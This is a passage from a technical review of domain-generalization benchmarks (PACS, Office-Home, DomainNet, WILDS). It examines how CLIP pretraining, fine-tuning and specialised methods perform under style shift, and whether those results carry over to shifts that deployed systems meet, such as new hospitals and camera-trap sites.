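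Fine-tuning did more damage on datasets with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.756 between the score and the change in accuracy. Averaging the two parts predicted the damage better than either part alone. The correlation was −0.608 for the class-name part and only −0.099 for the image part. The image part also gives strange results. Microscope slides of possible tumours score 0.8 and PACS photos score 29.6, which implies that the photos are less familiar. The combined score predicts damage from fine-tuning reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of style.

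Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 54.2% to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on every style in PACS and Office-Home. The table also shows a second experiment, in which Son and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet before fine-tuning the model.

| | Original CLIP, zero-shot | Original CLIP, fine-tuned | CLIP after forgetting, zero-shot | CLIP after forgetting, fine-tuned |
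|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS art painting | 95.2% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 87.0% |
| PACS cartoon | 96.7% | 87.4% | 94.6% | 82.8% |
| PACS photo | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| PACS sketch | 83.3% | 75.9% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Office-Home average | 77.9% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 68.1% |

To make CLIP forget, they adapted the method behind DANN, training the image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise rather than from images in another domain. At the same time, they trained CLIP on 595,000 ordinary image-caption pairs to preserve its other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet fell by 7 to 12 points in every domain, including photos, and almost to zero on quickdraw.

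This procedure takes much less compute than retraining CLIP without the unwanted images, but it is a poor substitute for a model that never saw them. On PACS sketches, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 30.0%, then rose to 71.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. ImageNet contains very few drawings, so it is unlikely to have taught CLIP to recognise sketches again. The procedure more likely disrupted the connection between sketches and class names without removing the underlying features.

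Son and colleagues also propose CLIP-DCA, a fine-tuning method that adds a second output to CLIP's image encoder. This output learns to recognise style, and the method penalises correlation between it and the output used for classification. With the original CLIP weights, CLIP-DCA averaged 94.8% on PACS after ImageNet fine-tuning, compared with 93.7% for zero-shot CLIP and 88.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Office-Home, it only matched zero-shot CLIP.

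The method learns style from 4,096 computer-generated pictures in 512 styles, including cartoons, charcoal sketches and oil paintings. Even fine-tuning therefore exposed the model to the PACS styles.

### Quick drawings and infographics

CLIP still has trouble with two DomainNet domains. These are Teterwak and colleagues' results for OpenCLIP on each domain:

| Held-out domain | Zero-shot | ERM | SWAD | CLIPood |
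|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 85.7% | 68.5% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| Clipart | 74.9% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| Painting | 68.7% | 55.7% | 66.1% | 72.6% |
| Sketch | 66.0% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Infograph | 49.6% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 52.9% |
| Quickdraw | 12.7% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 21.2% |

Quickdraw is probably the closest these datasets still come to an unseen style. Son and colleagues got a similar zero-shot score, 12.1%, with a different CLIP model. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) attributes CLIP's low accuracy on these drawings to how much they differ from its training data. Faulty drawings can't be the main reason, because Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on quickdraw and it reached 66.8%.

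Quickdraw is also the only domain where ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) beat zero-shot CLIP. On the other five, fine-tuning destroyed more useful knowledge than it added. SWAD, which does nothing specific to preserve CLIP's features, beat CLIPood by 4 points on quickdraw but lost to it on every other domain. One style is not enough to rank methods, but this result suggests that a method can do well on familiar styles by protecting CLIP's features and still be a poor choice for an unfamiliar one.

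Infographics are difficult for other reasons. CLIP scores 49.6% on them zero-shot, well above the 34.5% that Peng and colleagues' network reached after training on infographics. CLIP can read text in images, so it may benefit when an infographic about carrots contains the word "carrot". Many of its remaining errors may come from infographics that show several objects but have only one label, and better handling of style would not fix those errors.

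### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

Someone who needs to sort paintings or clipart can use CLIP without collecting any training images, and it will often be more accurate than a network fine-tuned for the purpose. For that use, it doesn't matter whether CLIP learned the style from the web or generalized from photos. Training on renditions also has little effect on accuracy on natural images, which fell by less than a percentage point when renditions replaced 13 million of LAION-Natural's 57 million images.

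Web-scale training solves the problem by making unfamiliar styles familiar, which only works for styles that are common on the web. If it gave CLIP a general ability to cope with new styles, the model trained on LAION-Natural should do well on renditions and ordinary CLIP should do well on quickdraw, but neither does.

The LAION-Natural experiment is a severe test because it removes nearly all renditions from the training data. PACS was designed to test the easier task of recognising sketches after learning from paintings and cartoons. Quickdraw is closer to that task, since CLIP had millions of other drawings to learn from, yet CLIP's accuracy on Quickdraw is still below 13%. But drawings made in a few seconds are unusually crude, so CLIP might do better on a new style with more detail.

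On balance, the evidence suggests that web-scale pretraining has removed most of the original test. A CLIP model's zero-shot score on PACS or Office-Home mainly reflects how well its pretraining covered those objects and styles. The gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on how much of that knowledge the method preserves. Both are useful to measure, but neither shows how the model would handle a style it had not encountered.

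Researchers can restore much of the original test by starting from the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on LAION-Natural and released. But these models learned from about a seventh as many images as the original CLIP, so a method that helps them may not help the stronger models that people use.

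## Do changes of style resemble the changes that deployed systems meet?

Li and colleagues argued that style shift was worth studying partly because people would have to deal with it in practice. Photos are plentiful, so anyone whose classifier fails on a new kind of photo can collect more of that kind, or collect photos varied enough to cover every kind in advance. This may be impossible for art, because too few examples of a particular style may exist to train a good model. A classifier for that style would have to learn mostly from photos and other kinds of art.

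### Are sketches and cartoons scarce?

PACS contains more than twice as many sketches as photos, and DomainNet's quickdraw domain has far more drawings than PACS has sketches, even though sketches are Li and colleagues' main example of a scarce domain. Cartoons are also easy to find online.

The argument is stronger for a narrow style, such as the work of one minor painter. PACS does not test that case, because its art painting domain pools paintings of many kinds. And if a style is rare, there are also few pictures to classify, so someone could often label them all by hand. A classifier that works on unseen styles is most useful when there are many small styles, or when nobody knows in advance which styles will appear.

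Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz object that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. They also ask why we should expect a network trained only on photorealistic images to recognise cartoons. They suggest more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities.

We can check the objection roughly with results from Venkateswara and colleagues. The middle column of the table gives results for a linear classifier trained on labelled images from the target domain, about 50 per class on average. The last column gives results for the best of eight adaptation methods, which used labelled images from one other domain and unlabelled images from the target.

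| Target domain in Office-Home | Trained on target labels | Best transfer from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 54.0% | 45.1% (from Real-World) |
| Art | 45.0% | 45.0% (from Real-World) |
| Product | 66.4% | 64.7% (from Real-World) |
| Real-World | 59.7% | 60.7% (from Product) |

For clipart, a classifier trained on the small labelled set beat the best adaptation method by 9 points, even though the classifier used fixed features and the adaptation method fine-tuned a whole network. This supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. For art, the labelled set had no advantage over labelled photos. Art is a mixed domain with few images in some classes, so it is closer to the scarce domain that Li and colleagues had in mind.

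The objection also applies to hospitals, up to a point, because a new hospital could label some of its own images. But labels cost much more there. Almost anyone can label a cartoon dog in a second or two, while a pathologist has to mark the tumour regions on a tissue slide, and the work starts again at every new hospital. These are the main reasons why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests are better motivated.

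### The photo domain

Neither side of this argument is a reason to hold out photos as the test domain. Li and colleagues call this the "least useful direction" for domain generalization, since photos are already abundant, but accuracy on photos makes up a quarter of the usual PACS average. Without it, ERM's average in DomainBed falls from 85.5% to 81.6%. On Office-Home, where two of the four domains are photographic, ERM averages 66.5% over all four but about 57% on Art and Clipart.

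*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives "generalizing from cartoons to photos" as an example of a shift that does not generally reflect real use. The criticism is fair for the PACS test on photos, but the other three tests are on paintings, cartoons and sketches, which is the direction Li and colleagues cared about.

### Hospitals and camera traps

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that deployed systems meet. One contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and another contains wildlife photos from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. The table compares them with PACS.

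| | PACS | Hospital slides | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible change | obvious, from one medium to another | mostly the colours of the stain | scenery, light and camera angle |
| Class frequencies | differ because of how people collected the images | equal in WILDS, but not in practice | differ greatly between cameras |
| Cues linked to the label | every style contains every class | stain and scanner, if hospitals see different cases | background, because each camera has its regular animals |
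| Meaning of the label | mostly stable, but outlines can be ambiguous | stable | stable, but people label inconsistently |
| Number of domains | 4 | 5 | 323 |

Hospital slides have the most in common with PACS. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before photographing it, and Koh and colleagues cite evidence that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets. The kind of tissue is the same everywhere but the pictures look different, which is close to the definition of style shift. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a purer case, in which researchers scanned identical slides on different devices. Models separated the classes about equally well on each scanner, but their confidence shifted.

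A change of stain is much less striking to a person than a change from photo to sketch, but it can have a large effect on a network. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten networks pretrained on tissue images in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. A simple classifier using the features of one network, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time but the type of cancer only 83.0%. They also examined errors on breast and colon cancer, for which they had images from all five centres. When Phikon-v2's features led to the wrong type, the most similar image of that type came from the same centre as the misclassified image in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

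Stain can also be a clue to the label. One centre in de Jong and colleagues' data supplied no liver or lung samples, so a network that recognised its stain could rule out two of the five labels. In PACS, recognising the style can't rule out any class, because every style includes all seven.

Hospitals may differ in more than style. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a comparison of 20 pathology models in which researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the features for each centre, but accuracy still dropped at other centres. Standardising the stain is a form of restyling, so either the corrections were imperfect or the hospitals differed in other ways, such as the patients they treat.

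Camera traps differ more from PACS. The WILDS camera-trap dataset has 203,029 photos in 182 classes, including one for photos with no animal. Each camera photographs the same background and the animals that live nearby, so a network can learn to associate a background with a species. Koh and colleagues trained a network with ERM on photos from 243 cameras. Its macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight, was 47.0 on new days at the same cameras and 31.0 at 48 other cameras. Average accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that performance fell most on rare species.

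Part of this difficulty comes from the changing mix of species, which is a real feature of wildlife monitoring. Class frequencies also vary in the artistic datasets, but only as a by-product of collection. DomainNet has the same number of quickdraw drawings for every class but very unequal numbers of paintings, and these counts are little guide to how often people would need to classify each kind of object. The hospital dataset in WILDS also has artificial class frequencies, because Koh and colleagues made half of the patches tumour and half normal, whereas the proportions in real hospitals would differ.

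PACS seems simplest in the meaning of its labels, since "dog" means the same thing in any medium. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) questions this because an outline that works as a sketch of one thing may look like something else in a photo. If so, style affects both how an object looks and how its appearance relates to its label. This is less of a problem for photos of animals, but camera-trap labels can be wrong for another reason. Some ecologists give every photo in a burst the same label, including photos taken after the animal has left.

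The number of domains may matter most for theory. Some guarantees for domain generalization assume that the source domains are random draws from a larger family. The camera-trap dataset comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, because Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras to training and testing at random. The hospital dataset shares one of the main weaknesses of PACS, since it has only three training hospitals, and Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive.

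Deployed systems may also have useful information that PACS lacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that domain generalization does not use details such as place and time, which could identify the training domains most relevant to a new one. For example, the operator of a new camera trap knows where it stands and which existing cameras are nearby.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose a more formal way to compare shifts. They divide the features of an image into those that determine its label and those that do not. For a picture of an aeroplane, the second group would include its colour and whether it is flying. These other features can cause trouble in two ways:

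- Diversity shift occurs when some features appear only in the training data or only in the test data. An example is the pencil line of a sketch, if the training data contains only photos.
- Correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both but has a different link with the label. An example is a background of snow that usually goes with animals in training and with vehicles in testing.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability distributions of the training and test data, $z$ a value of these other features, and $y$ a label. Ye and colleagues define the two quantities as

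$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains the feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either dataset. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

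For example, suppose there are two classes of digit, and half the digits in each dataset are red and half are green. In the training set, 90% of red digits belong to the first class and 90% of green digits to the second. In the test set, both figures are 10%. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If all the test digits were blue instead, the datasets would share no colours, so the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

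With real images, nobody has a list of the relevant features. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to look at an image and its label and guess whether they come from the training or the test data. The network has to reduce each image to eight numbers, which then serve as the features $z$. Ye and colleagues estimate how common each combination of these numbers is in the two datasets and apply the formulas. These are some of their results:

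| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

On this measure, changing style is the same sort of shift as moving to a new camera trap, since PACS is close to Terra Incognita and far from Colored MNIST. This is probably the best evidence that style shift resembles a shift that deployed systems meet. But the measure leaves out some of the differences described above. It gives every class equal weight, so it ignores changes in how common each species is.

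Training data can also contain misleading clues when the correlation shift is zero. Suppose deer always appear beside a certain bush at one camera, and that bush is absent from the new site. The bush adds to the diversity shift because it occurs in only one dataset, but a network that learned to recognise deer by the bush will still fail. Networks that rely on the background can therefore do worse on Terra Incognita even if its correlation shift is zero.

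Ye and colleagues stress that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how difficult it is. Office-Home has a much smaller diversity shift than PACS, but in their experiments ERM scored 63.3% on Office-Home and 81.5% on PACS. The number of classes, 65 in Office-Home and 7 in PACS, presumably matters more.

The estimates are also rough. With ResNet-18, the diversity shift for PACS ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, depending on the held-out style and the random split. With another network, one estimate reached 2.68, although the maximum should be 1. Ye and colleagues estimated a diversity shift of only 0.06 between ImageNet and ImageNet-R, with a correlation shift of 0.21. We would expect a large diversity shift, because ImageNet contains photos and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions.

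They advise testing methods on both kinds of shift. They compared fifteen specialised methods with ERM, adding a point for each dataset where a method scored above ERM's margin of error and subtracting one where it scored below. No method had a positive total on both kinds. RSC, MMD and SagNet beat ERM overall on the diversity datasets and lost to it on the correlation datasets, while VREx and GroupDRO did the opposite. For this reason, *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) proposes combining the ideas behind RSC and VREx.

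The points overstate some of the differences, because ERM's margin of error on PACS was so small that a lead of 0.1 percentage points counted as a win. Still, PACS and Office-Home contain almost no correlation shift, so a good score on them is little evidence of how well a method handles it. This could matter when a hospital uses the same scanner as a hospital that supplied training data but treats different patients, because the link between the look of the scanner's images and the diagnosis would have changed.

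Diversity shift also covers different kinds of change. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues suggest that Mixout gained most on Terra Incognita because that dataset has high diversity shift, which makes richer features especially useful. Ye and colleagues estimate that PACS has nearly as much diversity shift, but Mixout with ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points there. New backgrounds and new drawing styles probably call for different remedies, even though both count as new features.

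*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, describing diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, which is close to the assumption that Muandet and colleagues made in 2013.

### Where style does change in practice

Some systems have to recognise objects across styles. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on finding the photo that matches a sketch, using photos to search for paintings, and detecting objects in art with models trained on photos. For example, a shopper might draw a shoe to find one like it, or an art historian might look for paintings that contain a particular object.

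These uses need features that work across styles, but they seldom match the domain generalization test. A museum usually has its collection before it builds a search system, so it can train on the unlabelled paintings, which makes the problem one of domain adaptation. Sketch-based search often has to find one particular shoe, whereas the task in PACS is only to identify the category, such as dog or horse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work involved either matching individual items or domain adaptation.

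Venkateswara and colleagues built their method partly for image search. Their network turns each picture into a hash code, a string of 64 binary values, and similar pictures should get similar codes. A computer can compare these codes quickly and store them in little space. In one test, they had labels for art and wanted to search clipart. A network trained only on the art reached a mean average precision of 16.0%. Adapting the network with unlabelled clipart raised this to 33.3%, while a network trained on labelled clipart reached 62.2%.

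Perhaps the most obvious commercial use is in retail, where a shop has clean product pictures and wants to recognise the same things in photos that customers take at home. Office-Home includes this case, with Product as the source and Real-World as the target. Venkateswara and colleagues' method scored 60.7% on it, compared with 31.6% from Art to Clipart.

Little of that 29-point gap comes from clipart being harder to classify. With labels from the target domain, the linear classifier scored 59.7% on Real-World and 54.0% on Clipart, a difference of 6 points. The shop example is easier mainly because both domains are photographic and differ in background, lighting and viewpoint. The most commercially useful transfer in Office-Home therefore involves one of the smallest changes in artistic style. The retailer's real task is still harder, because it requires identifying the exact product, not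 just recognising a mug.

### Style as a controlled test of abstraction

Style shift may be worth testing even if few systems ever encounter it, because it can show which visual cues a network can do without. Li and colleagues wanted models that, like people, recognise a dog in a photo, a painting or a sketch. Their domains range from photos, the least abstract, to sketches, the most abstract. A sketch usually lacks colour, texture and background, so a network that recognises elephants in sketches can do so without those cues.

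Koh and colleagues accept part of this defence. They call datasets such as PACS important testbeds, because a well-defined shift makes controlled experiments easier. They also give an example of an artificial change that was useful in practice, in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on photos that were blurry to begin with.

But PACS varies more than style. Its sketches and photos mostly show different animals in different poses, and the amount of training data changes with the held-out style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz class only the two handwritten-digit datasets in DomainBed as synthetic, because researchers know exactly how their domains differ. They write that in the others, including PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, "domains vary in unknown ways". When a network fails on a PACS sketch, we can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was the missing colour,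 the missing texture or the odd proportions.

Style transfer gives researchers more control because they can change an image's appearance without changing the object. Geirhos and colleagues used it to make images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) uses it to control which styles appear with which classes. Researchers can make one style common for dogs in training and rare for dogs in testing, so that style becomes a misleading clue. This produces a correlation shift, which the standard PACS test does not measure.

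## Does success on style datasets carry over to deployed systems?

Researchers could test whether success carries over by running the same methods on style datasets and on deployed shifts, with the same network, pretraining and tuning rules. If it does, the methods that beat ordinary training (ERM) on sketches should also beat it at new hospitals and camera sites. The experiments closest to this design have had mixed results. Methods that do badly on style datasets tend to do badly elsewhere too, but those that do well often gain nothing on a deployed shift, and some lose a lot of accuracy.

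### PACS and wildlife cameras in DomainBed

DomainBed allows a simple first check, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and thirteen specialised methods on both PACS and Terra Incognita, where each test domain is a camera location left out of training. Let $x$ be a method's average accuracy on PACS and $y$ its average accuracy on Terra Incognita. The correlation between the two is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

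Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all fourteen methods. The correlation is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

With training-domain validation, the averages are 84.71% on PACS and 46.25% on Terra Incognita. SagNet is 1.59 points above average on PACS and 2.35 points above on Terra Incognita, so it adds 3.7 to the sum on top. IRM (invariant risk minimization), which looks for features that would lead to the same final classifier in every domain, is 1.21 points below average on PACS and 1.35 above on Terra Incognita, so it subtracts 1.6. Adding up all fourteen methods gives

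$$r = \frac{5.9}{\sqrt{13.1 \times 41.3}} \approx 0.25$$

This correlation is weak and very uncertain. With only fourteen methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, and leaving out just SagNet lowers $r$ to 0.10.

The differences between methods are also not much larger than the noise. A typical standard error is about 0.6 points on PACS and 1.1 on Terra Incognita, while the methods' scores have standard deviations of only 1.0 and 1.8. Chance therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the variance in scores on each dataset, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. A standard correction raises $r$ to about 0.4.

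The result also depends on how the models are selected. The same calculation gives 0.56 with leave-one-domain-out validation and 0.66 with oracle selection. With oracle selection, the same four methods come last on both datasets: IRM, DANN, C-DANN (a variant of DANN that matches features class by class), and ARM (which adapts to each batch of test images). A researcher could therefore have used PACS to rule them out. PACS was much less useful for finding improvements. Six methods beat ERM on PACS with oracle selection, but only Mixup also beat it on Terra Incognita.

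### Hospital, wildlife and satellite data in WILDS

Koh and colleagues tested three of DomainBed's methods on the WILDS datasets. They tuned each method on separate validation domains, such as a hospital that supplied neither training nor test images. In the satellite task, models classify how people use a building or piece of land, in images taken after the training period. The score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost compared with ERM, alongside the DomainBed results.

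| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Camera traps (macro F1) | Hospital slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +0.7 | +2.2 | +0.6 | +1.8 | −10.8 | −0.6 |
| IRM | −2.0 | −2.2 | −7.0 | −15.9 | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Group DRO | −1.1 | −0.5 | −7.6 | −7.1 | −1.9 | −1.5 |

IRM and Group DRO did worse than ERM on all six datasets, so their poor results on style datasets were a useful warning. CORAL's success on style datasets did not carry over reliably. It had the best overall average in DomainBed and gained a little on camera traps, but lost almost 11 points on hospital slides. Hospital scores had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between runs of the same method, so the true loss could be much smaller, but there is no sign of the gain that CORAL's style results would suggest.

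Unsurprisingly, CORAL failed to help at the new hospital. It can only make the features of the training hospitals more alike, and the test hospital's slides looked the most distinctive. It is less clear why CORAL did harm.

Group DRO did have one clear success in WILDS, on a text dataset where the task was to recognise toxic comments. It raised accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% on comments about whichever demographic group the model handled worst. The training data contained comments about every group but few about some of them, so giving those groups more weight helped. This is not possible for a new hospital or camera, because the training data contains no images from it.

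Advice on model selection may not carry over either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by validating on images from the training domains than by holding out a whole domain. Koh and colleagues found that validating on a separate domain was as good or better. They suggest the reason may be that WILDS datasets usually have many more domains than those in DomainBed, whose few domains are sometimes very different, such as cartoons and photos.

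WILDS covers only some of the shifts that deployed systems face, because Koh and colleagues chose shifts that substantially reduced accuracy and left out several realistic ones that did not. One of those left out was object recognition in driving scenes from different locations, which is close to the test on different cities that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended. A new location therefore does not always reduce accuracy much, and where ERM loses little accuracy, there is little for other methods to recover.

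### The same methods on sketches and hospital slides

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They ran the same six methods on several WILDS datasets and on DomainNet, where they trained on photos and tested on sketches. These were domain adaptation experiments, so the methods could also use unlabelled images. The unlabelled images came from the test domain for DomainNet, hospital slides and satellite images, but from other cameras for camera traps.

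CORAL and DANN here match the training images to the unlabelled ones. The other four methods work as follows:

- Pseudo-Label treats the network's own confident predictions on unlabelled images as if they were correct labels.
- FixMatch predicts the class of a slightly altered image, then trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy.
- Noisy Student fully trains one network, uses it to label the extra images, and trains a second network on the result.
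- SwAV pretrains the network on unlabelled images by learning to group different views of the same image together.

The first row of the table gives ERM's score, and the others show the change from it in points.

| Method | DomainNet, photos to sketches | Hospital slides | Satellite images | Camera traps (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9% | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 |
| CORAL | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
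| DANN | +3.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | +0.2 | −14.3 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| FixMatch | +14.3 | −11.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Noisy Student | +3.8 | +4.7 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| SwAV | +2.3 | +9.4 | +1.5 | −3.2 |

Five methods beat ERM on DomainNet's sketches. Only Noisy Student and SwAV also beat it on hospital slides and satellite images, and no method beat it on camera traps. Anyone choosing a method from the DomainNet results would have picked FixMatch, which was by far the best on sketches but lost 11 points on slides from the new hospital.

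Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch may suffer because it updates its guessed labels from the start of training, when the network is still poor. Noisy Student guesses labels only after its first network has finished training. The starting weights may matter too. On DomainNet, the network started from ImageNet weights, so its early guesses were probably better than on hospital slides, where it started from random weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FixMatch also lost accuracy on satellite images, where the network started from ImageNet weights.

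The comparison has an important flaw, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned the methods on labelled sketches for DomainNet but on separate validation domains for WILDS. They followed common practice and acknowledge that tuning on the sketches overestimates performance on DomainNet. The overestimate may account for some of the smaller gains on sketches, but probably not for the 25-point difference between FixMatch's two results.

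Real labels helped much more than most of these methods. Sagawa and colleagues had labels for the extra camera-trap and satellite images but hid them from the methods. When they trained ERM with those labels, macro F1 on camera traps rose from 32.2 to 44.0, even though the extra photos came from different cameras than the test photos. For the satellite data, the extra images came from the test domain, and worst-region accuracy rose from 34.8% to 58.7%. These gains support Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's argument for collecting some labelled data, at least where people can afford to label it.

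Some deployed tasks also differ from PACS in what the model has to produce. One WILDS task is to draw boxes around heads of wheat, and another is to estimate a region's wealth from satellite images. None of the methods that Sagawa and colleagues could apply to these tasks beat ERM. Methods that rely on altered copies of an image are hard to use for the wheat task, because cropping a photo may remove some of the wheat heads the model should find.

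### Does any method work on every kind of shift?

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested 19 approaches on six datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. Four datasets contain simple objects whose properties, such as shape and colour, researchers can control. The other two contain hospital slides and camera-trap photos from WILDS. None is a style dataset, so the study can't show directly whether PACS results carry over, but it does show how much the best method depends on the kind of shift.

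For each dataset, Wiles and colleagues chose one property as the label and another that the model should ignore, such as the hospital. They then created three kinds of shift:

- A spurious correlation is a kind of correlation shift. For example, most ellipses might be blue in training but not in testing.
- In low-data drift, some values of the property to ignore are rare in training.
- In unseen data shift, some of its values are missing from training altogether, much as when researchers hold out a style in PACS.

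No method was best in every case. CycleGAN, a network that learns to change the property a classifier should ignore, for example by making an image look like it came from another hospital, did best on spurious correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet did best on low-data drift. It also ranked among the best for unseen data shift overall, but only because of its results on the four simpler datasets. Augmentation and DANN did best on hospital slides, while a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, did best on camera-trap images.

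Wiles and colleagues tested domain generalization methods including CORAL, IRM, DANN and SagNet, and found that these were rarely much better than ordinary image augmentation. They are still more optimistic than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about progress since ERM, mainly because they also count pretraining and augmentation as improvements.

Whether a method generalises can depend on the task, even when the images stay the same. In one experiment on simple shapes, every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour of an unfamiliar shape, but not all did when the task was to name a shape in an unfamiliar colour. Colour is presumably easy for a network to recognise whatever the shape.

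DANN's results on hospital slides also differ between studies. It was among the best approaches for Wiles and colleagues but lost almost 14 points for Sagawa and colleagues. Wiles and colleagues used it to make the training hospitals' features alike, while Sagawa and colleagues used it to match the training slides to unlabelled slides from the test hospital. The two teams also used different networks, so we can't tell which difference mattered. We therefore can't reliably predict how a method will do at a new site from its name alone.

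### Why augmentation can help at a new hospital

Data augmentation is probably the best example of an idea that helps on both style datasets and hospital slides. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM with and without strong augmentation, which blanked out part of each image and made two random changes to it, such as rotating it or shifting its brightness, contrast or colours. Augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, but on DomainNet sketches only from 34.9% to 35.9%.

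Colour jitter probably helps because, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, it imitates the differences in stain between hospitals. The network then learns to rely less on the exact shade of the stain. Restyling helps on PACS in much the same way. Colour jitter helps much less on DomainNet sketches because it can't turn a photo into a line drawing.

However, when Wiles and colleagues tested each change separately, colour jitter reduced performance on the same hospital dataset. Sagawa and colleagues combined colour jitter with many other changes, which may have produced much of their gain. Their scores also had standard deviations of about 7 points between runs. Strong jitter might also remove useful colour information along with the differences in stain.

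Both results fit Wiles and colleagues' general rule that augmentation helps when it imitates how the domains differ and can waste the network's capacity when it doesn't. If no simple change imitates the difference, they recommend learning one from the data, as CycleGAN does. A researcher can therefore reuse the idea behind restyling at a new hospital, but has to work out again which features to vary.

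### Larger networks and broader pretraining

Gains from changing the network carry over better than gains from most specialised methods. In DomainBed, the larger ResNet-50 improved ERM by 6.4 points on PACS and 6.1 on Terra Incognita with augmentation, and by 3.6 and 6.5 points without it. On the photo-only VLCS, the gain with augmentation was just 1.7 points.

Larger networks also score higher in later results on the WILDS camera-trap dataset. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a web page that collects published scores, lists a macro F1 of 41.4 for ERM with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, and 33.3 for a rerun of the ordinary ERM baseline. Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks, reached 43.3 with ViT-L. FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same kind of loss used in its pretraining, reached 46. The best listed variant of CORAL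 scored 34.6. These scores come from different teams and training setups, so they only roughly indicate how much each change contributed.

The score of 46 is far above the 31.0 that Koh and colleagues got from ERM at new cameras, and close to their 47.0 at familiar ones. But it leaves much more room for improvement than CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of about 97% on PACS. The comparison is loose, because PACS has only seven easy classes. CLIP has probably also seen far more drawings of dogs than blurry night photos of rare animals, so web-scale pretraining may remove more of the style shift than of the camera shift.

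Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet photos did not always help with specialised images from hospital slides or camera traps. For hospital slides, the choice of pretraining data matters. Sagawa and colleagues used SwAV to pretrain a network on unlabelled slides from the test hospital, which raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0 points. As with CLIP and drawings, the network improved because its pretraining included images from the test domain.

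Even training on a large collection of relevant images may not remove the problem. De Jong and colleagues tested networks pretrained on tissue images and found that the networks' features still encoded which medical centre a slide came from. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the machine learning researcher Olawale Salaudeen questions the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. His main concern is spurious correlations. For example, a model that associates cows with grass may label any animal on grass as a cow.

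### Can these datasets reveal reliance on misleading clues?

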